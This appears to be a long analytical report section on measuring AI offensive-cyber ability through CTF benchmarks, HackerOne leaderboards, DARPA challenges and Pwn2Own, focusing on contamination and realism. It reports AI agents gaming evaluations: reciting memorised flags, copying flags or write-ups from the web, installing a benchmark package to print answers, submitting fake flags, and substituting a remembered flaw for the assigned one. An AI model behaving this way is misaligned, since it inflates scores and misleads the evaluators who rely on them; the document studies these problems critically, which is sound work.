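The most damaging kind of prior exposure is to the exact task and its published solution. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes a case from InterCode-CTF, a stored collection of 100 picoCTF challenges. The challenge linked to a program whose help option would reveal the flag. The model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, could not download the program and found only empty files on its own machine. It then wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and gave the correct flag from memory, a string that is useless outside the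 contest.

A model may instead have seen a close variant of the task. For example, an author might take an old password program, change the story and scramble the stored password with a different formula. A model that has memorized the old write-up can use it to decide where to look, but it still has to read the new code and work out the new flag. The more of the difficulty lies in the unchanged part, the more misleading the score is. Experienced human players have a similar advantage.

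Knowing the general technique is ordinary expertise, and the fastest human teams at AI vs. Humans relied on it too. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) turned 1,086 write-ups into 3,992 questions to test how much of this knowledge models have. Having it does not guarantee success, however. CAI's developers, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, report in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) that models scored about 70% on security questions but succeeded in only 20–40% of attack-defence scenarios.

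Finally, an agent can find the answer online during the run. In another case from *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the website it was supposed to attack. It found a write-up containing the flag in the organisers' public code repository. The write-up explained how to download the site's version history and search it for the flag, but the agent did neither. On a stored benchmark, looking up a flag makes the score as misleading as memorising it does. A new contest should have no published solutions, so a search should turn up only techniques, which human players routinely look up too.

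### Why live contests are harder to contaminate

Organisers of live contests usually set new challenges and keep them secret until the start, which is why Anthropic describes contest challenges as novel. A model that finished training before the contest cannot have memorised the solutions. Static benchmarks mostly reuse challenges from past contests. NYU CTF Bench, one of the best known, draws on contests held between 2017 and 2023, so any model trained on data from 2024 may have seen its solutions.

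Even in a live contest, solutions may already be available, because an author may reuse an old challenge or players may post solutions before a long event ends. Pointer Overflow had been running for seven weeks when CAI joined, which was long enough for answers to spread, though this does not mean that CAI used any. Some agents do take answers from the web during a live event. At picoCTF in 2026, agents submitted fake flags from online repositories.

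Developers can also train agents on large archives of old challenges. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* discusses CTF-Dojo, a training collection of 658 challenges. Training on 486 successful attempts raised agents' success rates by up to 11.6 percentage points. Much of that gain may be real skill, but an agent trained this way will already know any challenge that an organiser reuses from the archive. CTF-Dojo's developers kept attempts that produced the flag, without checking how, so agents could have learned shortcuts as well as techniques.

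### How researchers detect contamination

One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) ran the same agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and in five live contests in 2025. The agents combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two harnesses, and had up to three attempts per challenge at about $3 per attempt. To avoid distorting the human rankings, the agents shared one team account, and software passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

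The agents solved 14.4% of the stored challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Each of the three models did more than twice as well on the stored set. However, the live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues judged the difficulty broadly similar from the contests' rating weights on CTFtime, but they acknowledge that these weights are a crude measure and that they could not separate difficulty from contamination. The live sample was also small. The published rates imply that it had 176 challenges, of which the best combination of model and harness solved 17 and the worst solved nine. Contamination did not change the order of the models, which was the same on both sets.

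Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the task. Solves on the stored set fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 29%. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the models no longer recalling solutions. But a model can't reliably ignore part of its training on request, and one that tries may also stop using general knowledge that would help. The drop suggests that recall contributed to the solves, but it is a poor measure of how much.

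Rewriting the tasks is a cleaner approach. *Capture the Flags* (2026) presents a tool that generates altered versions of a Python challenge, for example by renaming variables, inserting comments or making the code harder to read. The tool runs a reference solution to confirm that the original attack still works on every version. If a model solves the original but fails when only the names change, it was probably relying on memory of the text. Failure on a heavily scrambled version is harder to interpret, because the code is also harder to understand. A model that remembers the method of attack may still solve every version.

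Researchers can also inspect transcripts of what an agent did. This works best for detecting online lookups, which leave visible traces. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents a web search tool, its success rate on the stored set rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other eight. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every answer, and printed the flag. The increase works out to 62 extra solves, so cheating could account for all of it, although some of the 71 cases may be repeated attempts at the same challenge.

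Lookups were much rarer in tests by the US standards agency NIST, which used AI reviewers to search its transcripts. At least 0.3% of its runs on Cybench succeeded because the agent found a flag or walkthrough online. NIST identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. The difference from Lee and colleagues' result is unsurprising, because their agent was instructed to start with a web search. CyberScoop reports that models also searched the internet for solutions in tests by AISI. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting off internet access, but a model can still use solutions it has memorised.

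The largest of these transcript studies suggests that models rarely recall flags openly. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, six leading models made 1,435 attempts on 240 stored challenges and recovered 1,056 flags. The transcripts showed a supporting attack for 72.9% of the flags, and sound reasoning but no attack for another 10.9%. They showed neither for the remaining 16.2%. Most of those flags (151) had been left exposed in the challenge files or environment, and only 17 came from memory or an online source.

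Those 17 cases are 1.6% of the recovered flags. This is a lower limit on contamination because a transcript shows what an agent did but only sometimes where it got the idea. A model that remembers a write-up and carries out each step would appear to have solved the challenge on its own. This may be why transcript studies find so little contamination even though scores on old and new tasks differ so much, but differences in difficulty, models and harnesses could also explain the score gap. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* recommends live or regularly refreshed tasks for this reason. However, researchers cannot rerun a live contest to find out how much of a result was luck.

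### ExploitBench and its rebuilt version

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, show how hard it is to tell how much of a score comes from memory. One of the tests was ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent gets V8's source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working attack. A program then checks for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making V8 run code of the attacker's choice.

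Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra could not build an attack on the assigned flaw, CVE-2023-6702. It then recalled a different flaw in the same old version of V8, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to achieve code execution.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI built a second set, made up of 20 serious V8 flaws, because of contamination. OpenAI chose flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training cut-off. The release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the results on both sets.

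| Model | Public set | Rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% when it hit fewer limits on the number of steps) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | Not stated |

The 61 points that Astra lost don't measure how much of its score came from memory, because the rebuilt test was also harder. It required attacks on official Chrome releases, whereas the public set uses V8 outside the browser. OpenAI also says that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Every task in the public set can be solved, since Astra got a perfect score on it.

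The rebuilt set also requires the agent to use the specified flaw, so switching to a remembered one, as Astra did with CVE-2024-0517, should not count. This restriction can lower scores considerably. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, but only 157 through the intended flaw.

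The scoring seems to differ as well. On the public set, OpenAI counted the best result from five attempts at each flaw. Astra's 39% on the rebuilt set is probably an average over repeated attempts, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, not a whole number. Its best-of-five score on that set could be anywhere from 39%, if it always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the rest, to about 92%, if it had a 39% chance on every flaw and each attempt was independent.

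Partial credit complicates the comparison for Sol but not for Astra. Models earn some credit on the public set for progress short of code execution, but none on the rebuilt set. Sol's 78.5% may include many incomplete attacks, while Astra could reach 100% only by achieving code execution in every task.

Results from other models do little to explain the gap, because OpenAI published rebuilt scores only for Astra and Sol. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley found that, in their main set-up, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 public flaws. GPT-5.5 achieved it on none in that set-up and on one in OpenAI's own coding tool. Lee and Brumley also published their code and the transcripts from the publicly available models, which are another possible source of exposure for later models.

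Astra can do more than recall solutions from memory. On the rebuilt set, it scored more than three times Sol's better result, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. On SRE-Bench, whose 262 reverse engineering tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, Astra solved 88% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 56% for Sol.

Mythos Preview provides similar evidence. It built an attack on CVE-2023-6702, the flaw Astra failed to exploit in OpenAI's example. The attack worked nearly every time, whereas the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues, who work for the model's developer, quote Seunghyun Lee of the ExploitBench team as saying that no public information existed on the technique. In a separate test they ran, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 flaws in a set of smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). All 12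 exploits became public after every tested model's training cut-off.

OpenAI could separate the effects of memory and difficulty by testing older and newer flaws with the same kind of target, number of attempts and scoring. It could also run a model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer flaws, those flaws would probably be harder, and contamination would explain less of Astra's drop.

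### Why memorised attacks still matter

A working method is just as useful to an attacker if the model memorised it. Many organisations are slow to install updates, so a model that knows old flaws well could break into real systems without discovering anything new. Lee and Brumley note that Google also rewards attacks on known flaws, offering $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working attack on a V8 flaw, even after the patch is out. On this view, excluding everything a model has memorised would understate the danger.

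This is a good argument about techniques and attacks on real software. Astra failed the assigned task by switching to CVE-2024-0517, but the same move could work against someone who had not updated their browser since 2023. The public ExploitBench score is therefore relevant to attacks on outdated software. The rebuilt score is a better guide to the period just after a flaw becomes public, when many users have not yet installed the fix. Both tests specify which flaw to attack, so neither score directly measures how well the agent finds new ones.

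The argument is much weaker for most CTF challenges, because the vulnerable program is usually invented for the challenge. A memorised solution is useful to an attacker only if its technique applies to real software. Even for real flaws, attackers can often use published exploit code already, so a model adds more if it can adapt that code to a different software version or make it reliable. Performance on rewritten or recent tasks is better evidence of that ability than a high score on old ones.

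## Bug bounty leaderboards and vulnerability-finding contests

Contests to find unknown flaws in real software avoid much of the contamination problem, because there are no published solutions to memorise. Their tasks are also closer to an attacker's work than most CTF challenges are. In the best-known AI result of this kind, a system called XBOW reached first place on a leaderboard of the bug bounty platform HackerOne in June 2025. The significance of that ranking depends on how HackerOne awards points.

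### How HackerOne awards reputation

HackerOne's main leaderboards rank entrants by reputation, a points total based on the reports they submit. Under HackerOne's current rules, a researcher starts with 100 points and gains 7 when a company confirms a report ("triaged") or fixes the flaw ("resolved"). A report closed as "informative", which usually means it is accurate but needs no action, earns nothing. The researcher loses 5 points for a "not applicable" report and 10 for spam. A duplicate, meaning an issue that someone has already reported or the company already knows about, earns at most 2.

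A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the same programme's other payments. Bounties at least one standard deviation above the programme's mean earn the full 50, so a larger bounty can earn fewer points than a smaller one from another programme. For example, a $500 bounty earns 50 points at a company that pays $300 on average, with a standard deviation of $200. A $2,500 bounty earns only 10 at a company that pays $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000.

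Reputation also rewards volume. A hundred confirmed reports that earn no bounty are worth 700 points, while ten reports with top bounties are worth 570. An entrant can therefore lead the leaderboard without finding the most serious flaws or earning the most money.

### XBOW's rise to first place

XBOW is the name of both a startup and its AI system, which tests websites and web applications for flaws. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, a post by HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins, XBOW says it ranked 11th in the US after about three months of experiments, having submitted 65 reports, including 20 critical findings.

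In June 2025, XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* announced that its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to HackerOne, that leaderboard ranks only people who have selected the US in their profile. In August, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), a post by XBOW's head of security, reported that the system had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. The post also said XBOW would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and focus on testing customers' software before release.

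By the June announcement, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had resolved 130, triaged 303, and marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as informative. Another 36 were closed as not applicable, most of them by XBOW's own staff. A further 33 were new, and 125 awaited a decision. These figures total 1,044, leaving about 16 reports unexplained.

The valid share depends on the denominator and on how one treats duplicates.

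| What counts as valid | Out of | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All listed reports | 130 ÷ 1,044 | 12% |
| Resolved or triaged | All listed reports | 433 ÷ 1,044 | 41% |
| Resolved or triaged | Reports with a decision | 433 ÷ 886 | 49% |
| Resolved or triaged | Reports with a decision, without duplicates | 433 ÷ 678 | 64% |
| Resolved, triaged or duplicate | Reports with a decision | 641 ÷ 886 | 72% |

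The 49% figure best measures how often XBOW told a company about a valid flaw the company didn't already know about. The 72% figure is closer to how often XBOW found a real flaw, but it is probably a little high, since some duplicates may repeat invalid reports. The 12% figure understates XBOW's accuracy, because companies may take months to fix a confirmed flaw. Judging whether XBOW was more accurate than its human rivals would require the same breakdown for them.

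XBOW also says in its announcement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real issue. This is inconsistent with its own figures, which include 245 reports that companies or XBOW's staff had closed as informative or not applicable.

The triaged reports made XBOW's rank somewhat provisional. They made up 70% of its accepted total, and under the current rules HackerOne takes back the 7 points for a triaged report if the company later closes it without resolving it. XBOW says most of its triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually pay nothing, and that these programmes had acknowledged the flaws but not fixed them.

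In the 90 days before the announcement, companies rated the severity of 885 of XBOW's reports: 54 critical (6%), 242 high (27%), 524 medium (59%) and 65 low (7%). Companies had accepted only 433 reports in total, so more than half of these ratings belong to duplicates, rejected reports or reports still awaiting a decision.

The number of reports had risen more than 13-fold since XBOW's early experiments, while the number of critical ones had not quite tripled. XBOW counted the early critical findings itself, and companies assigned the later ratings, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that XBOW climbed from 11th to first mainly by submitting many more reports that were not critical.

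### Targets, validators and human review

HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than XBOW could test. The company used language models, with some manual curation, to extract the permitted targets from each programme's rules. The process failed at least once, when a programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

Software then scored each site on signs that it was worth attacking, such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, the technology it used and any firewall. It also compared the sites' text and screenshots to group near-identical copies, because a flaw in one was likely to exist in the others. Part of XBOW's success therefore came from choosing where to look. Attackers who don't care whom they hit can also choose targets this way, but that doesn't help someone who wants to break into one particular bank.

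A separate program called a validator checked each possible flaw that XBOW found. To confirm cross-site scripting, for example, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, a validator opened the page in an automated browser and checked whether the code ran. Some validators used a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, prefers fixed checks. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he says there are many "good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability.

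XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, put the false-positive rate at between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. That is much lower than the 28% of decided reports that ended as informative or not applicable. The two figures may measure different things, because a validator can establish that code ran in a browser, but not that the company running the bounty considers it a problem or that its rules cover it. XBOW says many of its informative reports fell under exclusions, such as flaws in other companies' software.

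XBOW calls its findings fully automated, but its security team reviewed them before submission, as HackerOne required. Under Prins's rules for "hackbots", HackerOne's name for AI bug hunters, human experts had to investigate and confirm every potential flaw first. XBOW has not published how many findings its reviewers rejected, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the review improved the results. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that, before this review, operators gave the system a web address and sometimes login details, and engineers adjusted it if a task took more than 100 attempts.

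### The dispute over XBOW's rank

The main criticism was that XBOW had won on volume. Prins told CyberScoop that such tools did well on volume but that AI "does not yet excel in business impact". XBOW scored around 17, apparently on HackerOne's scale of 1 to 50 for a flaw's severity and reach. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner who had worked for Walmart and the US government, thought XBOW's badges on the platform were for some of the more basic flaws that automation can find.

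Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said the flaws that hacking agents find are relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program, an advantage AI also has in CTFs. Prins gave the contrasting example of a loophole in a business process that lets someone do something the company never intended. A tester has to understand what the application is for to recognise such a flaw.

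De Moor rejected the description of XBOW's findings as shallow and promised to publish more complex examples. XBOW had already cited a previously unknown flaw, affecting more than 2,000 machines, in a Palo Alto Networks product for remote access to company networks. This shows that XBOW could find at least one important flaw, but the severity ratings are better evidence of what it usually found.

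Others objected to ranking a company with several staff and venture funding against individuals. The complaint is reasonable on grounds of fairness but matters less for judging danger, since criminal groups and governments also have staff and money. HackerOne responded by ranking individuals separately from companies and other groups. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* presented the change as a way to show how much people contribute alongside automated systems. The leaderboard pages also have a ranking based only on high and critical flaws, and separate views for paid and unpaid programmes. First place among individuals for critical flaws in paid programmes would be much stronger evidence of skill than first place overall.

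De Moor also told CyberScoop that XBOW's system had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run. The economics differ for an attacker, because stolen data or a ransom can be worth far more than a bounty. Still, in 2025 this method was an expensive way to find mostly medium-severity flaws.

### Bug bounties in 2026

By 2026, freelance researchers reportedly led HackerOne's rankings again, many of them using AI for part of their work. Their return to the top does not show that people had overtaken AI, because XBOW had stopped competing for rank and a leaderboard does not measure how much of a freelancer's work an AI did.

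The number of AI-written reports rose sharply in 2026. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by HackerOne's vice-president of operations, dates the change to February, when new models and tools came out and report volume across the industry more than doubled. The third quarter was HackerOne's busiest on record, with 130% more reports than a year earlier. Lee calls January 2026 part of a "human-only submission era", which can't be literally true, because XBOW had topped the leaderboard in 2025.

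Some of the new reports were useful, but others were duplicates, could not be verified or lacked enough detail for a company to act on. Public programmes received more of them than private ones. Duplicates were a particular problem for programmes covering open-source code, because several researchers would run AI scanners on the same code and find the same flaws. When that happens, the points go mainly to whoever reports first, so a high rank may reflect speed more than skill.

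HackerOne has not banned AI, but it holds researchers responsible for the quality of their reports, including any drafted by AI. It now requires identity checks before anyone can submit to a paid programme. Its AI agents close obvious spam, duplicates and invalid reports. By November they handled close to half of all reports, which suggests a large share of submissions had little value. A person reviews an automatic closure if the researcher comments on it.

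Lee says the proportion of useful reports is improving but gives no figure for it. In October, HackerOne moved about 2.4 times as many reports towards a decision as a year earlier, and checked 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. These processing figures show that the platform was coping with the increase in reports, but they don't measure how many of the extra reports described real flaws.

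### The Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem

DARPA's contests provide better evidence of what a system can do without people. The first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, held its final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, before modern language models existed. Seven automated systems attacked and defended programs they had never seen before. The systems had no outside network connection, so their developers could not help them. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

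*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes the contest from the winning team's perspective. Systems earned points for attacks that worked on their opponents' programs. The organisers also tested each repair for security, speed and whether the program still worked, then gave it to the other systems, which could copy it or look for a way round it. If a repair slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to leave the flaw in place.

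Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the contest. It found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs until it crashes. It found the rest by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would lead the program down a particular path. The two methods complemented each other, because symbolic execution often reached a promising part of the code where fuzzing then found the bug.

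Mayhem then became the first machine invited to play in DEF CON's human contest (DARPA, 2016). It finished last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points, against 113,555 for the winner and 73,368 for the team just above it, according to the organisers' final scores (LegitBS, 2016). Brumley reports that Mayhem led some human teams on two of the three days.

Mayhem finished first of seven and then last of 15 within a few days. Last place was respectable because the finalists included some of the world's best hackers, and Mayhem would almost certainly have ranked higher in an open contest. But the organisers had built that year's game around Cyber Grand Challenge tasks, which Mayhem was designed for, so its result doesn't show how it would have done at an ordinary DEF CON contest.

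Brumley, who led ForAllSecure and advised the winning human team, saw both sides' strengths firsthand. The human team suspected that one line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an attack in a fraction of a second because it could track a very complicated program state. People were better at judging where to look and could invent kinds of attack that nobody had programmed Mayhem to try.

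### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge moved from purpose-built programs to real open-source software and gave its entrants access to language models. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, entrants found 37% and patched 25%, according to DARPA.

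*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later raised the count of real flaws from DARPA's initial 18 to 25, of which the systems patched 12. The real flaws are stronger evidence than the planted ones that AI can find what human developers have missed. They also rule out that the systems only recognised the organisers' style.

The planted flaws varied greatly in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested standard tools on each flaw separately, under good laboratory conditions. Many fuzzers running at once, without a language model, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code correctly patched 33 when given an input that triggered the flaw. A system that had applied such tools reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three.

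Language models helped most with flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Together, the finalists found 22 of these, 15 in tasks that pointed to a recent change in the code. Triggering some of them required an input in a complicated format, or one that would pass a mathematical check, which random variation is unlikely to produce. The models could read the code and work out what input the program needed.

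The final ranking mostly reflected reliability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to breakdowns in the other systems. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori also lost second place because of penalties for inaccurate submissions. Several of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, but they worked from the organisers' records, and their finding weakens the case that their own team was better at finding bugs.

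Experts who reviewed the patches from the study's two standard agents found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's were wrong despite passing the automatic tests. Some of the wrong patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. In the contest itself, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Another finalist, Shellphish, submitted only correct patches, probably in part because it filtered them strictly. Wrong patches are a serious problem for defenders but not for attackers, who only need to find the flaw.

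DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that the widely quoted $152 per task is the cost per successful submission, which could be a flaw, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report or a set of linked findings. Total spending was $359,000, or about $4,500 for each of the 79 distinct planted and real flaws that the systems found. The cost per flaw is this high partly because seven teams were searching for the same ones.

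### Pwn2Own in 2026

Pwn2Own entrants must demonstrate a working attack live, not only report a vulnerability. No published ranking compares an autonomous AI with the contest's human entrants, but there is documentation of how entrants used AI at the 2026 events.

The Berlin contest in May reached capacity for the first time, and the organisers closed entries early. TrendAI connects this with AI agents, which make it easier to find flaws. Human teams took the top places. The winner, the DEVCORE Research Team, earned 50.5 points, twice as many as the runner-up. In one attack, DEVCORE's Orange Tsai combined four flaws in Microsoft Edge, none catastrophic by itself, so that opening a single web page would compromise the computer.

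TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes what teams told one of the company's researchers. All those interviewed had used a language model at some stage. Nearly all used one to write the required explanation of each attack, which is not evidence of hacking ability. Many also used coding agents to search for bugs, and reported a high rate of false positives. Others used AI mainly to develop their attacks, particularly to disguise them from security software.

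The researcher thought speed was AI's main advantage, because an agent could read large amounts of code much faster than a person. Several teams found similar bugs in the same coding tools, and two attacks on Claude Code duplicated earlier ones in the contest. An entrant's result could therefore depend on the random order in which teams took turns.

Pwn2Own Ireland, held in October, had more than 60 entries (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026). It produced 98 zero-days and awarded $1,262,000 in prizes (Gibson, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, 2026), including $560,000 for attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone (Kovacs, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, 2026). The Berlin event produced only 47 zero-days, but its targets were different, so the increase doesn't measure progress in AI.

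### From a flaw to an intrusion

These contests differ in what an entrant has to produce and in who chooses the target.

| Contest | What earns points | Who chooses the target | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | A report that a company accepts | The entrant | Yes, but many now use AI |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Working attacks and safe repairs | The organisers | Only in Mayhem's later DEF CON entry |
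| AI Cyber Challenge | An input that triggers a flaw, a patch or a correct assessment | The organisers | No |
| Pwn2Own | A live attack on a patched product | The entrant, from a list | No separate AI entrant |

Most of these leaderboards and contests satisfy two premises better than CTFs do. Their tasks involve real software, except in the Cyber Grand Challenge, and unknown flaws are new to the model even if the general technique is familiar. DARPA's contests also satisfy the premise that the AI worked alone, which XBOW's entry only partly met. But rank on HackerOne reflects skill less well than rank in many CTFs, because entrants attempt different tasks and can gain points through volume.

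Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack. In the AI Cyber Challenge, an input that crashed a program could count as proof of a flaw, even if nobody could use the crash to take control. In an earlier study described by Brumley, Mayhem examined 37,391 Linux programs and found 13,875 new bugs, but only 250 attacks that would give an intruder a command line. A company may accept a report of cross-site scripting once the researcher shows that the injected code runs, but a criminal would still have to get a victim to open the page and then gain something from it.

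Pwn2Own comes closest to a real attack, but some of its winning entries start partway through one. DEVCORE won $200,000 for an attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email server, that took full control of the server from a machine with few privileges on the same company network. An outsider would first have to get into that machine. After taking the server, they would also have to find the valuable data and remove it without the company noticing.

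## What real attacks require that contests leave out

The sixth premise needed to infer danger from a contest placement is that the contest's conditions resembled a real operation. For most contests, this is clearly false. Even at Pwn2Own, where entrants attack real products, nobody has to stay hidden or use the access they gain. But a test may be able to predict success in real attacks without resembling them. Psychologists have debated since the 1940s whether tests in general must resemble what they predict.

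### Resemblance and prediction

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" with a narrower meaning than it has now. Schmuckler explains in *Ecological Validity* (2026) that Brunswik used it for the relation, such as a correlation, between the information reaching a person's senses and an object in the world. For example, the size of a car's image on the eye is a useful but imperfect cue to the car's distance.

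Brunswik's separate idea of representative design is more relevant to hacking contests. As Holleman and colleagues describe it, researchers should first specify the situations they want to draw conclusions about, then sample tasks from those situations as they sample people from a population. *Keep it real*, a paper on methods in neuroscience, recounts Brunswik's complaint that psychologists had a "double standard" because they sampled people but not tasks. Contests have the same imbalance. CAI's ranking at Cyber Apocalypse compares it with 8,129 human teams, but on only 62 challenges, which the organisers chose to make a good contest rather than to represent real break-ins.

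Hand-picked tasks can also separate features that usually occur together. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, which applies representative design to tests of symptom-checking apps, gives the example of age and disease. If researchers vary patients' ages independently of their illnesses, people who rely on the usual link between the two may decide differently than they would in practice. A CTF similarly distorts an attacker's situation by putting a flaw in every target.

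Researchers gradually conflated Brunswik's two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean how closely a study resembles real life. Schmuckler warns that researchers now often use the term as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. Writing on AI has mostly adopted the newer meaning. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Brunswik for this newer meaning, defining the term by how closely benchmark tasks resemble real workflows. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found very few rigorous ones. Among other things, the review recorded whether a person would really use a model in the way each task required.

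Clinical psychologists distinguish between how closely a test resembles daily life and how well it predicts a person's functioning there. *EPELI*, a paper on a virtual-reality test, calls these "verisimilitude" and "veridicality". Verisimilitude is a matter of judgement, as *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* points out, while veridicality requires data. A test can have one without the other. *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia* describes a review of six studies in which both traditional and lifelike tests of planning and self-control were associated with patients' everyday abilities, as rated by clinicians and relatives. Yet some patients perform normally on the traditional tests and clearly struggle in daily life.

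A realistic test can also mislead. Robotics researchers often test in simulation, and *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) accepts a simulated score as a substitute for real performance only once it agrees with real trials. *SimVerity* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent that passes in simulation fails in deployment. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) similarly says that an agent benchmark's relevance to a real product must be "established, not assumed". Listing the differences between contests and attacks therefore shows only where a contest placement could mislead.

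### What a Jeopardy contest leaves out

A Jeopardy contest concentrates on one part of an intrusion, exploiting a flaw in a given target, and simplifies or omits most of the rest.

| Part of an intrusion | In a Jeopardy contest | In a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A short list, with categories and point values | Many systems of unknown value and difficulty |
| Finding a flaw | Every challenge has a solution | A system may have no usable flaw |
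| Linking steps | Mostly separate problems | Later steps depend on access gained earlier |
| Staying unnoticed | Failed attempts cost little or nothing | Failed attempts can alert defenders |
| Confirming success | The contest site accepts or rejects the flag | The attacker has to interpret unclear signs |
| Reaching a purpose | The flag earns points | Access is worth something only if the attacker can use it |

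Contest challenges are guaranteed to have a solution, which affects how long it makes sense to keep trying. Suppose that half of all real systems have a usable flaw, and that an agent has an 80% chance of finding the flaw within a day if there is one. After a day without success, the chance that a flaw exists has dropped from 50% to about 17%, so the agent should probably move on. In a contest that chance is still 100%, so the agent should continue. Contests also label challenges by category, so a player who opens one labelled "cryptography" already knows roughly where the weakness is.

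Contests can test linked steps if organisers design them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) argues that well-chosen CTF challenges are a valuable proxy for the risk of real attacks, because they can use known flaws from real software and a suitable series can reproduce an attack's successive stages. This argument is fair for carefully designed tests, but it applies less well to a typical open contest, where a team stuck on one problem can earn just as many points on another. An intruder who can't get past the first machine has no access to the second. Even in a well-designed series, the organisers ensure that a path exists, whereas a real foothold may give no further access.

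Retries are risky when an attacker needs to stay unnoticed. An agent with 30 tries at a 10% chance each succeeds about 96% of the time if failed tries can't alert a defender. If each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, the success rate falls to about 68%, and with a 20% chance it falls to about 36%. Detection matters less to an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit, because they can move on to another victim after being shut out.

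Defenders can also plant decoys, such as fake passwords, that reveal an intrusion when someone touches them. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading material affects agents on CTF challenges. Without decoys, six models captured 41% of the flags across 11 web challenges. The researchers then added fake flags, false hints and dead-end pages to challenges that the stronger models had solved, leaving the original solution intact. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns, and on a defended network every extra step is another chance of being noticed. Some models failed challenges they had solved before, while others were largely unaffected. Nobody had warned the agents about decoys, so a better prompt might help.

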